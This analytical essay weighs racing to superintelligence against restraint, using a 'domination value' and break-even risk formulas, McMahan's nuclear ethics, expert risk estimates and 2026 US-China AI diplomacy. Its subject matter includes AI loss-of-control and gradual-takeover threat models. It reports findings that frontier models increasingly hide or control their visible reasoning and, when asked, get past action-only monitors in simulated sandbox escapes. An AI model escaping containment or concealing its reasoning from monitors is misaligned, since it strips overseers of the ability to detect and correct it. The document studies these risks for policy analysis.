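McMahan gave five reasons to expect war under deterrence. Both sides were building weapons suited to a first strike, competing to develop new technology, and risking war through accidents and false alarms. Deterrence also encouraged other countries to get nuclear weapons, and it fed mutual fear and hatred. A disarmed United States might face nuclear blackmail, but the Soviets would risk provoking it and other countries into arming themselves. They would then also have to govern a huge country united against them. These estimates are the weakest part of the argument, and McMahan partly conceded this when he called the increased risk of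 domination "a matter of speculation". The philosopher Gregory Kavka challenged the sixth step with a different decision rule, under which deterrence could be the better policy.

The essay is distinctive in considering people who do not yet exist. McMahan accepted that most scientists thought nuclear war unlikely to kill everyone. But it might, and even a war that humanity survived would leave fewer descendants with worse lives. A critic could reply that concern for future people counts only against domination, because people who are never born lose nothing, while people born under Soviet rule have to live under it.

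McMahan answered with a point from the philosopher Derek Parfit. If the Soviets ruled the world, different couples would meet and have children at different times, so eventually nobody alive would have existed without the Soviet victory. As long as their lives were worth living, these people could not complain that the victory had made them worse off. Any objection to domination made on their behalf must therefore be impersonal, meaning that it compares whole futures rather than depending on harm to particular people. McMahan argued that, from an impersonal point of view, it matters more that future people exist and have lives worth living than that they are free of Soviet rule, especially since that rule "could not be expected to last forever".

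McMahan had other reasons for valuing future generations. Much of what people do would lose its point if nobody came after them, and the development of human culture may be valuable in itself. He also argued that if creating a person with a miserable life is wrong because it harms that person, then creating a person with a good life must benefit that person, and there is a moral reason to benefit people. Someone could object that an act is wrong only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist. McMahan rejected that principle because it would allow the living to adopt a policy that gave them small benefits but left everyone in the distant future with much worse lives, as long as the policy also changed who was born.

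If good lives add value, however, an enormous population with barely worthwhile lives might seem better than a smaller, flourishing one. McMahan avoided this result, known as the Repugnant Conclusion, by treating quality and quantity of life as separate values and generally giving more weight to quality. His view therefore supports a d above 0 when the alternative is extinction and people under the rival have lives worth living. But d could still be far below 1, because a permanent fall in the quality of life could be an enormous loss.

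### Would AI-backed domination ever end?

McMahan was confident that Soviet rule would end, and he was proved right five years later, when the Soviet Union collapsed. This is the best historical argument for a high d. Unlike extinction, a bad government leaves survivors who can outlast it and whose descendants can rebuild what it destroyed.

Advanced AI might remove the ways in which tyrannies have usually ended. It could make revolt harder and human enforcers less necessary. Foreign rivals have defeated tyrannies, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage would have no serious rivals left. Even a dictator's death might change little if AI systems kept carrying out the dictator's instructions. McMahan thought the Soviets would face insurmountable problems in governing a hostile United States, but a dominant state with advanced AI might not face them.

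How long the rule would have to last to count as permanent depends on how far ahead a person looks. A regime with a 1% chance of falling in any given century would last 10,000 years on average. That is longer than recorded history, and effectively permanent for someone thinking about their grandchildren. But the Earth could stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and on that scale 10,000 years is brief. A person who gives great weight to the very distant future may therefore have a high d even if domination would probably last for hundreds of generations, but only if they are confident that its chance of ending never drops to zero.

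It is hard to be confident that a rival's victory would or would not lead to lock-in. No government has ever had superintelligence to help it stay in power, but the rulers of one that did could still quarrel, lose interest in their ideology or choose to loosen their control. Lock-in is a serious possibility, and it is the main reason the Cold War argument for a high d does not fully apply.

### How good would a Chinese-led future be?

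A recent online debate among people concerned about the long-term future addressed this question. It began when someone who works on international AI governance, and who claims no special expertise on China, tried to estimate what the world would be like if the Chinese Communist Party came to dominate it through AI. The approach was broadly utilitarian, so it valued democracy and human rights only where they affect welfare.

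The estimate of ordinary welfare was fairly optimistic. A government sure that nobody could overthrow it might have less reason to punish dissent, and superintelligent planning might avoid economic disasters like the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that led to mass famine in China around 1960. Persecution of minorities would be a tragedy but, on this reasoning, would affect a small part of a future population of trillions. By this method, the destruction of a people counts for little because so few of them would remain, which shows how much the method leaves out. The estimate came with the caveat that authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed once they were secure.

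Even so, it concluded that an American lead would be better. It argued that the best possible futures probably require moral ideas that nobody has had yet, and that open societies are more likely to find and adopt them. It compared China with Taiwan, which shares much of China's culture but is a liberal democracy, to suggest that the obstacle is China's political system and not "Chinese values". On this view, a Party-led future might be pleasant for most people but still miss most of the good that was possible.

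Other participants raised several objections:

- The estimate treated the Party's present outlook as fixed, although China's leaders have changed their worldview several times in a century. The reply was that superintelligence could be used to stop such changes.
- It overlooked Chinese moral philosophy. Mohism, an ancient Chinese school, resembles utilitarianism in judging actions by their consequences for everyone.
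- A party that is at least nominally communist might share the wealth from AI more equally than the owners of American AI companies would.
- American democracy might not survive the arrival of advanced AI.
- Even if a Chinese-led future were worse, the cost of raising international tension to prevent it might be greater than the benefit.

One participant was torn but thought they might slightly prefer a future dominated by the Party. Another noted that China ranks 68th of 147 countries in the World Happiness Report, below Taiwan and South Korea but above some democracies. How happy people in China are today is weak evidence about life under a superintelligent state, but it counts against the idea that life under the Party is not worth living.

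The estimate implies that d is close to 0 if domination would be pleasant but a controlled win could be astronomically better. In the earlier table, raising only the value of a controlled win, from 100 to 1,000, would cut d from 0.44 to 0.04. A person can therefore have a very low d because they have high hopes for their own side, even if they believe nothing terrible about the rival.

### Does a win by one's own side deserve the value 1?

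A controlled win has the value 1 by definition, but people often picture it as the best future they can imagine. Mateusz points out that advocates of racing usually assume American dominance would be good, when this is a separate claim that needs defending.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a strong case that a successful American project would probably undermine the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect. An AI powerful enough to defeat other states would also give the people who controlled it unprecedented power at home. Courts, elections and legislatures work because no single group can ignore them, and a group with superintelligence might be able to. Racing would make this worse because the government would have to build the system quickly and in secret, leaving the public little say. Mateusz describes a similar danger, in which the government and the AI's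 creators form a small ruling class.

The two victories are still not equal, because a country with independent courts and a free press has at least some chance of keeping its new power in check, while a one-party state starts without those protections. The size of that advantage depends on whether the institutions would hold in the critical months.

Adding this doubt to the earlier numbers raises d. If there is a 30% chance that one's own side would, after winning, become a permanent but mild dictatorship, worth 40 like the rival's, the average value of a win falls from 100 to 82 and d rises from 0.44 to 0.56. If a win by one's own side were no better on average than domination by the rival, d would be 1, and there would be no reason to risk losing control in order to win. Someone who preferred the rival's victory would have a d above 1.

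For people in other countries, d may already be close to 1. McMahan observed that American governments had shown no more concern for the rights of people in their client states than Soviet leaders had for people in theirs. People who would have no say in either government have less at stake in which side wins, but just as much to lose if AI escapes control.

### When domination would be worse than loss of control

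The value of liberty can make d low but not easily negative, because dead people have no liberty and powerless survivors of an AI takeover would have very little. Someone who would choose loss of control to avoid subjection must think that life under the rival would be worse than no life at all, that submission would be a wrong no consequences could excuse, or that an AI would probably treat people better than the rival would.

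The possibility of suffering on a vast scale is a more powerful reason. A human ruler might want to hurt people, whereas an AI that killed them as a by-product of its plans would have no particular wish to. A regime with a cruel ideology and the technology to stay in power permanently could keep people, or digital minds capable of suffering, in torment for as long as it lasted. A small probability of something bad enough can outweigh all the milder possibilities. In the table, changing the value of permanent and cruel domination from −60 to −1,000, while keeping its chance at 10%, moves d from 0.44 to −0.6.

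A cross-cultural survey discussed in the online debate suggests that the wish to punish people forever is more common than one might hope. Some 16% to 19% of Chinese respondents and 10% to 14% of Americans consistently endorsed ideas such as creating a system to make people who deserved it feel unbearable pain forever. The researchers kept only 1,084 of their 2,980 respondents after removing those who seemed inattentive or unreliable, and a critic wondered whether the remaining answers were still noisy. The survey also covered ordinary people, whose views may differ from those of the people who would control superintelligence.

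If the figures are roughly right, they pose a problem for both sides. The risk of a cruel ruler lowers the value of one's own victory as well as the rival's, and an AI outside human control could also cause immense suffering as a by-product of its aims. Imagining a horrifying version of domination is not enough to make d negative, because d depends on the average outcome.

### Finding a person's d

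To find someone's d, we can return to the choice between certain domination and a gamble on a controlled win. Starting with a low risk of losing control, we raise it until they would rather submit. If r is the highest risk they would accept, the gamble at that point is worth (1 − r) × 1 + r × 0, and since they are indifferent between the gamble and domination,

d = 1 − r.

Someone who would accept a 70% risk of losing control but no more has a d of 0.3.

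A person with a negative d would accept any risk in this gamble, even 100%, so we need a different gamble to measure their d. Suppose loss of control is certain unless they accept a gamble between domination and a controlled win. If s is the highest chance of domination they would accept, then s × d + (1 − s) = 0, which gives d = −(1 − s) / s. A person who would accept at most an 80% chance of domination has a d of −0.25.

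McMahan's sixth step suggests a third method, which is closer to the decisions governments face. We ask how many percentage points of extra domination risk a person would accept to reduce the risk of losing control by one point. If the answer is k, then d = 1 − 1/k. A person who would accept two extra points has a d of 0.5, and one who would accept ten has a d of 0.9. McMahan likewise noted that the more important it is to prevent nuclear war, the more extra risk of Soviet domination we should accept to prevent it.

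The methods should give the same answer. A person who would accept a 70% risk of losing control to escape certain domination should also accept about 1.4 extra percentage points of domination risk for each point of loss-of-control risk removed. Real answers may not match, because people find it hard to think about probabilities and may treat a certain disaster differently from a likely one. They may also switch between thinking about their own lives and about everyone who might ever live. An interviewer would therefore need to say whose interests count, how long domination would last and what loss of control would involve, or leave those points open and ask for the person's own estimates. Otherwise the interviewer couldn't tell whether a difference in d came from different values or different forecasts.

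## How racing and restraint change the chance of each outcome

Comparing racing with restraint requires four probabilities as well as a domination value. Two are the chances of loss of control, p under racing and q under restraint. The other two are the chances that one's own side wins if the builder keeps control, a under racing and b under restraint. Nobody has measured any of them. The evidence is mostly expert opinion, plus facts about today's models that may not hold for stronger ones.

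### Why haste raises the risk of losing control

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites several works for the claim that racing trades safety for speed. The oldest is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which models several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety finishes first, and its AI stays under control with probability s. Any team can therefore move faster by choosing a lower s, and the winner's choice sets the risk for everyone.

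The teams value a rival's success somewhere between disaster and their own victory, so the model already contains something like the domination value d. Suppose two teams know each other's ability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth d × s. The follower holds back as long as d × s is at least s − Δ, so the most safety the leader can afford is

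s = Δ / (1 − d),

or full safety if the result is above 1. With d at 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.4 brings that chance down to 20%, and a leader who is 0.5 ahead need not compromise at all.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams can increase the danger, and that the danger grows when teams know more about their own and each other's abilities. The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that safety precautions always slow development and that developers know how much safety they are giving up. Real developers often don't know this. The model does explain why a team that cares about safety might still cut corners when a rival is close behind.

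Racing raises the risk of losing control in several ways, most simply by leaving developers less time to find and fix problems in one model before they use it to build the next. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that things can go wrong at many stages, including long after the first AGI. Small differences in care therefore add up. If each of five generations of AI has a 3% chance of escaping control, the total risk is about 14%. If more time for testing cuts the chance to 1% per generation, the total is about 5%.

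Competition also draws effort away from safety. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a "superalignment" team, which was supposed to build an automated alignment researcher. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the company disbanded the team in 2024 and reportedly broke the promise. OpenAI's competitors at the time were mainly other American companies, so this is evidence about racing in general more than about rivalry with China.

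Secrecy makes mistakes harder for outsiders to catch. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, by the independent AI evaluator METR, examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That may well be a good reason, but the public still cannot check the evidence.

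A race also encourages people to hand decisions to machines. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and might tempt states to let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. People could lose control even if every system does what its users intend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a gradual takeover in which each company or government relies on AI a little more to keep up with its competitors, until people no longer control the institutions they depend on.

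### How high is the risk now?

The largest survey of expert opinion is *Thousands of AI authors on the future of AI*, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023 and published in 2025. They surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The median respondent put the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power at 5%. The median was 10% when the question specified humans' inability to control AI as the cause. The second question covers only some of the cases included in the first, so its true probability cannot be higher, and the change in wording alone was enough to double the answer.

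Some researchers gave higher figures in 2026. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), by Geoffrey Irving, estimates about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. Irving is a former chief scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. He does not claim precision, and says the number reflects fundamental disagreements that he does not expect anyone to resolve in time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on alignment for longer than most organisations, is at the top of the range. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human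 AI this decade.

These numbers are not direct estimates of p. Hubinger and Irving are talking about everyone dying, while p also includes futures in which people survive without power. Their forecasts also assume the world's actual course, which mixes racing with some caution. People who expect a disaster are more likely to go into safety research, so safety researchers' average estimate is probably higher than that of equally informed people in other fields. Even so, the estimates make it hard to defend treating p as negligible, as Andreessen did in 2023.

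Tests of existing models provide more concrete evidence, but only about whether those models could cause a catastrophe now. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models it covers are very unlikely to have severe, hidden misalignment throughout their behaviour. If that is wrong, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm. Its argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that the models do not have this misalignment.

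In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

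If the risk is low because the models' ability is limited, it will rise as they become more capable. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found the danger from the July models low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Meanwhile, one of the main ways of catching a misaligned model is getting weaker. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so people or other AI systems can check it for signs of trouble. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Recent models told to escape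 weak simulated sandboxes also got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often. The institute thinks no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning. Researchers asked for the behaviour in these tests, so the results show what models can do but not how often they would do it unprompted.

### How much of the risk does racing add?

The case for restraint depends on the difference between p and q, so a high p alone is not enough to justify it. Someone who thinks racing carries a 10% risk and restraint 2% has more reason to slow down, as far as loss of control goes, than someone who puts the figures at 50% and 48%. If MIRI is right that any smarter-than-human AI built this decade would be catastrophic, it makes little difference which country builds it or how careful that country tries to be. One state's restraint would then help only by delaying everyone or by leading to a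 mutual halt.

Experts have said much less about how racing or restraint affects the danger than about its overall size. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of training models there and at OpenAI, accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". That is an insider's testimony that haste is making things worse, but it includes no estimate of how much worse.

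The best argument that racing adds little to the risk of losing control is that alignment research may depend on having powerful models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this argument, though they oppose racing. Results from weak systems often fail to carry over to strong ones, so researchers need to study strong ones. Capable AI could also do alignment research, as OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher assumed. If both are true, slowing AI development also slows the research that would make it safe.

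The argument was more convincing before researchers had the current models, which Amodei considers rich material for alignment work. Automated alignment researchers could help a great deal, but only if people can tell whether their work is honest, and the loss of visible reasoning makes that harder. A racing laboratory would also be under pressure to use its automated researchers to make AI more capable. More time with each generation of models would therefore probably lower the risk, although nobody has a good basis for saying whether by a tenth or by two thirds.

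### What restraint leaves behind

Because q counts everyone's AI, it is a sum over all the possible builders. If B is a builder's chance of building advanced AI first under restraint, and F is its chance of then losing control,

q = (B × F for one's own side) + (B × F for the rival) + (B × F for each third party).

The same sum gives p when it uses the chances that apply under racing. The earlier illustration, with p at 15% and q at 5%, fits a contest where one's own side has an 80% chance of building first if it races and a 50% chance if it holds back. It also assumes that the two sides are equally careful and, optimistically, that when one side slows down, its rival's chance of losing control also falls from 15% to 5%.

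The next table varies only how careful the rival is. If one's own side builds first, it still has a 15% chance of losing control after racing and a 5% chance after holding back. The table assumes there are no third parties.

| Rival's chance of losing control if it builds first | p (racing) | q (restraint) |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, whatever one's own side does | 13% | 5% |
| 15% if one's own side races, 5% if it holds back | 15% | 5% |
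| 15%, whatever one's own side does | 15% | 10% |
| 25%, whatever one's own side does | 17% | 15% |
| 35%, whatever one's own side does | 19% | 20% |

If a rival ignores a state's restraint but is no more reckless than that state would be in a race, restraint still removes a third of the risk, but it removes almost none if the rival is very careless. Once the rival's chance of losing control passes about 32%, restraint raises the overall risk because it gives the more dangerous builder a better chance of going first. This is the most coherent version of the argument that leading makes AI safer, and it requires the rival to be more than twice as careless as a racing state.

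Restraint does less harm if it barely changes who builds first. If holding back lowered one's chance of being first only from 80% to 70%, q would be 14% even against the rival in the last row, well below the 19% risk under racing. Third parties raise q under either policy, and a long delay gives them more time to catch up.

### How careful would China be?

For an American government, much of q depends on whether Chinese laboratories would keep control of what they built. One reason to doubt that they would is that they publish few safety evaluations, as Anthropic's *2028* paper pointed out. Another is that Amodei expects projects linked to the Communist Party to accept risks that American companies try to avoid. Most of the evidence that they would keep control comes from what Chinese officials and scientists have said.

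*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the article may express only the journal's own view, and it did not call for slowing down.

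The article followed other Chinese efforts to promote AI safety. In 2025 a group of leading Chinese researchers and policy thinkers set up the China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, called this a pivotal moment for the country's governance of advanced AI, though they expected the association to face substantial challenges at home. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued for putting safety first in *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview in the state newspaper China Daily subtitled "Better slow than sorry". By September, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks that worried Anthropic's researchers. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI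 Governance from China* (2026) collects similar statements, some made at the United Nations, but MIRI wants an international halt, which gives it a reason to look for encouraging signs.

Chinese and American speakers may not always mean the same thing by AI "loss of control". *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, explains that the term has no established definition in Chinese writing and that authors generally use it for any failure to achieve what they consider control. That could include a chatbot that evades censorship. Chen Yixin, the head of China's top intelligence agency, warned in September that AI could immediately endanger the Party's hold on power, according to The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026). A government with that fear has a selfish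 reason to want obedient AI. But it may put its effort into controlling what AI lets citizens do, which would not stop a superintelligence from escaping.

Chinese companies are enthusiastic about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Many safety researchers fear this step more than any other. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the concept a very plain idea. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, describes self-improvement as both a critical path to AGI and a new risk to human oversight (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*). American laboratories are also pursuing self-improvement, so this is not evidence that China is more reckless.

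### What the talks between Trump and Xi add

If the rival responds to restraint by slowing down or taking more care, q falls towards the figures in the upper rows of the table. The diplomacy of late 2026 gives a first indication of whether China would respond this way. Before Trump and Xi met in September, Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that experts thought the two leaders were unlikely to agree to slow AI down. In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Rapley (2026) imagined Xi answering such a request by telling the Americans that if they were worried about their own AI, they should do something about it.

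Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" due to meet by November. The dialogue could build on unofficial meetings that Chinese and American experts have held quietly for several years. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* lists loss of control among the subjects they discuss.

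Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both sides kept to it, the agreement would close off one way a race could lead people to give up control. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

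EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain it. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Neither government has promised to slow down, and Xi gives up little by calling for caution while China is behind.

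The statements and the talks are strong evidence that China's leaders have considered the danger. They are much weaker evidence of what Chinese laboratories would do with a nearly finished model that might be unsafe. Chinese developers' published testing is weaker, so it is plausible that they would be somewhat more likely to lose control than American developers, but nobody has produced evidence that they would be more than twice as likely.

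### How big is the American lead?

The chances of winning, a and b, depend first on how far ahead a state is. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap in computing power looks bigger. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American computing power in late 2025 at about ten times China's, which it equates with one to two years of progress.

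The two estimates differ partly because ideas spread. Astral Codex Ten argues that advances in one country quickly spread to the other or are stolen, and that Chinese laboratories have trained their models mainly on American chips stockpiled before export controls or smuggled in. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on research security, describes every American frontier laboratory as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated".

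Nobody can verify that from public evidence, but if it is even partly true, racing raises a by less than its supporters expect. A laboratory that works twice as fast does not double its lead if a spy can copy each new model, and the rival then gets more capable AI without the understanding its makers gained while building it. Better security would raise both a and b without requiring anyone to go faster.

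The answer also depends on what a state has to lead in. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese plan that some observers call "fast follow". China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chipmaking. Until then, it would accept models one to two years behind the American ones and try to win by using them more widely, in factories, robots, drones and weapons. If superintelligence arrives within that time, the plan probably fails, because having the better model would matter more than having more robots. If it doesn't, the United States could have the best models throughout and still fall behind, and training the next model sooner would do little to help.

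### What safety measures cost

Most safety rules that American legislators have considered would hardly affect the lead. They would require the largest companies to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Astral Codex Ten estimates that testing might cost a company like OpenAI $25 million, while training a new flagship model was expected to cost $25 billion to $75 billion. AI lab employees suggested that delays and added complexity would bring the full cost of the rules to about 1% of the cost of training. Outside audits and technology for tracking chips might add another 1%.

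On these figures, a tenfold advantage in computing power would fall to about 9.8-fold. If a tenfold advantage is worth T months (here 12 to 24), an R-fold advantage is worth roughly T × log₁₀ R months. This conversion allows a comparison with other policies.

| Policy | Advantage in computing power afterwards | Approximate loss of lead |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, disclosure and audits | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
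| Selling advanced chips to China | 2 times | 8 to 17 months |
| A three-month pause in development | 10 times | Up to 3 months |

The figure for chip sales comes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which projected that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling, and about 2 times as much if China could also buy advanced chips. The table applies the last ratio to the two countries' total computing power, not just what they add in 2026, so it overstates how quickly the loss would come. It still suggests that a politician who fears domination should worry more about chip exports than about safety tests.

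Some safety rules may even protect the lead. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report how they secure unreleased models against theft, and tracking chips would make smuggling them harder. Astral Codex Ten defends safety regulation and may underestimate the delay it causes, but even if the true delay were ten times its estimate, it would amount to weeks.

The estimate covers rules for companies that are still developing AI at full speed, but a pause can shrink the lead by as much as a month for each month it lasts. The loss may be smaller if the rival depends on copying the leader, since there would be less new work to copy.

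### Is China racing at all?

Both a and b also depend on what the rival is trying to do. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten had reached a similar view in late 2025 from China's fast-follow plan, arguing that a government that expected AI to improve itself rapidly would not be so relaxed about staying one or two years behind. The essay makes an exception for Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek.

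That picture is changing, at least among companies. Chow (2026) reports in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that by June 2026 Chinese developers were trying to close the gap in self-improving AI. jacquesthibs has the impression that they have started to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. This would explain why they can pursue self-improvement eagerly while worrying less than some American researchers about where it leads.

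If China is not racing, the United States could slow down for a while and probably still finish first, so b would be close to a. Racing would then bring most of the extra risk of losing control but only slightly reduce the risk of domination. If Chinese companies are racing but their government is not, b is lower, though still higher than it would be against a national project with first claim on the country's scarce chips. A decision by Beijing to pool those chips for a single attempt at superintelligence would be a much clearer warning than a company's announcement that its next model will train itself.

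## The risk level at which expected value turns against racing

The expected value of a policy is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. With a domination value d and the four probabilities p, q, a and b, we can calculate the expected values of racing and restraint, and then find the break-even risk, which is the chance of losing control at which racing stops being the better choice.

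### The simplest case

Suppose that a race can end only in a controlled win or in loss of control, and that restraint makes domination by the rival certain. Racing then offers a chance of 1 − p of an outcome worth 1, and a chance p of an outcome worth 0, so its expected value is 1 − p. Restraint is worth d. The two are equal when

break-even risk = 1 − d.

Someone with a d of 0.3 should race as long as p is below 1 − d, or 70%. This calculation reverses the imaginary choice we used to find a person's d. Armstrong and colleagues call 1 − d a team's "enmity" towards its rivals.

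Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a "double-digit risk" of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the simplest case, anyone with a d below 0.9 would accept a 10% risk, including people who think life under the rival would be tolerable. This case favours racing so strongly because it assumes that racing rules out domination and restraint guarantees it.

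### The general formula

In practice a state that races may lose, and a state that holds back may win anyway. Under racing, the builder keeps control with probability 1 − p. If it does, there is a chance a that one's own side has won, which is worth 1, and a chance 1 − a that the rival has won, which is worth d. Loss of control adds nothing because its value is 0. Restraint works the same way, with q and b in place of p and a:

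value of racing = (1 − p)[a + (1 − a)d]

value of restraint = (1 − q)[b + (1 − b)d]

If we set these equal and solve for p, we get

break-even risk = 1 − (1 − q)[b + (1 − b)d] / [a + (1 − a)d].

With a at 1 and both b and q at 0, this shrinks back to 1 − d.

This example uses the invented values a = 0.8, b = 0.3 and q = 0.05. If d is 0.3, the bracket for racing is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. Restraint is worth 0.95 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.48. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.56, so the break-even risk is 1 − 0.56, or 44%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of d.

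| d | Value of racing if the builder keeps control | Value of restraint | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.70 | −0.05 | None |
| −0.2 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 80% |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 64% |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 15% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 5% |

A person who considers the two catastrophes equally bad should race unless p exceeds 64%. Someone who considers domination much closer in value to victory than to loss of control should stop racing when p reaches 15%. In the last row, the rival's victory is as good as one's own, so the break-even risk equals q and the person should choose whichever policy is less likely to end in loss of control.

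The formula is easier to interpret in another form:

break-even risk = q + (1 − q)(a − b)(1 − d) / [a + (1 − a)d].

The second term is the *extra* risk worth accepting to race. It depends on how much racing improves the chance of winning (a − b) and how much better winning is than domination (1 − d). If either is zero, no extra risk is worth accepting.

We can also fix p and solve for d. With the values from the start of the report (p at 15%, q at 5%, a at 80% and b at 50%), the two policies tie when d is about 0.67. Racing is better for anyone who thinks domination is worse than that; otherwise restraint is better. Roussel and colleagues similarly hold the risk from racing at 15% and ask how bad a catastrophe must be before a state should pause alone. For two equally capable rivals in a winner-takes-all race, with moderate uncertainty about the technology, their formula puts the threshold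 at about 2.2 times as bad as a safe win is good, which corresponds to a d of 0.68.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the example with d at 0.3 and a break-even risk of 44%, and changes one input at a time.

| Change | New break-even risk |
|---|---|
| d rises from 0.3 to 0.5 | 31% |
| b rises from 0.3 to 0.6 | 20% |
| b falls from 0.3 to 0 | 67% |
| a falls from 0.8 to 0.6 | 33% |
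| a rises from 0.8 to 0.95 | 50% |
| q falls from 5% to 0 | 41% |
| q rises from 5% to 30% | 58% |

The acceptable level of risk depends heavily on b, the chance of winning despite restraint, which gets much less attention in public debate than p. A politician who says that slowing down would hand the world to China is setting b to 0, which makes a 60% risk of losing control acceptable. If the United States would still have a 60% chance of winning after slowing down, the same politician should refuse to race at any risk above 20%. A higher estimate of b could therefore change their mind about racing even if their views of China and AI safety stayed the same.

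A large lead usually raises both a and b, and the effect on b can be more important. A state far ahead of its rival might win 95% of the time if it raced and 85% if it held back. With d at 0.3 and q at 5%, its break-even risk is only 12%. For a state that is even with its rival, with a at 50% and b at 10%, the break-even risk is 46%. The state that is ahead has less to gain by racing because it would probably win even if it held back.

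The formula uses the same d for both policies, but racing could make domination harsher by leaving the rival frightened and hostile. If losing a race were worth only 0.1 while submitting after restraint were still worth 0.3, the break-even risk would fall from 44% to 41%. The effect is small because a state with an 80% chance of winning would seldom face the harsher domination. It would be larger for a state that expected to lose.

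### "They will lose control anyway"

A common argument for racing is that restraint would achieve little because the rival would keep going and lose control of its own AI. In the formula, this means a higher q. With d at 0.3, raising q from 5% to 30% lifts the break-even risk from 44% to 58%, which makes racing easier to justify.

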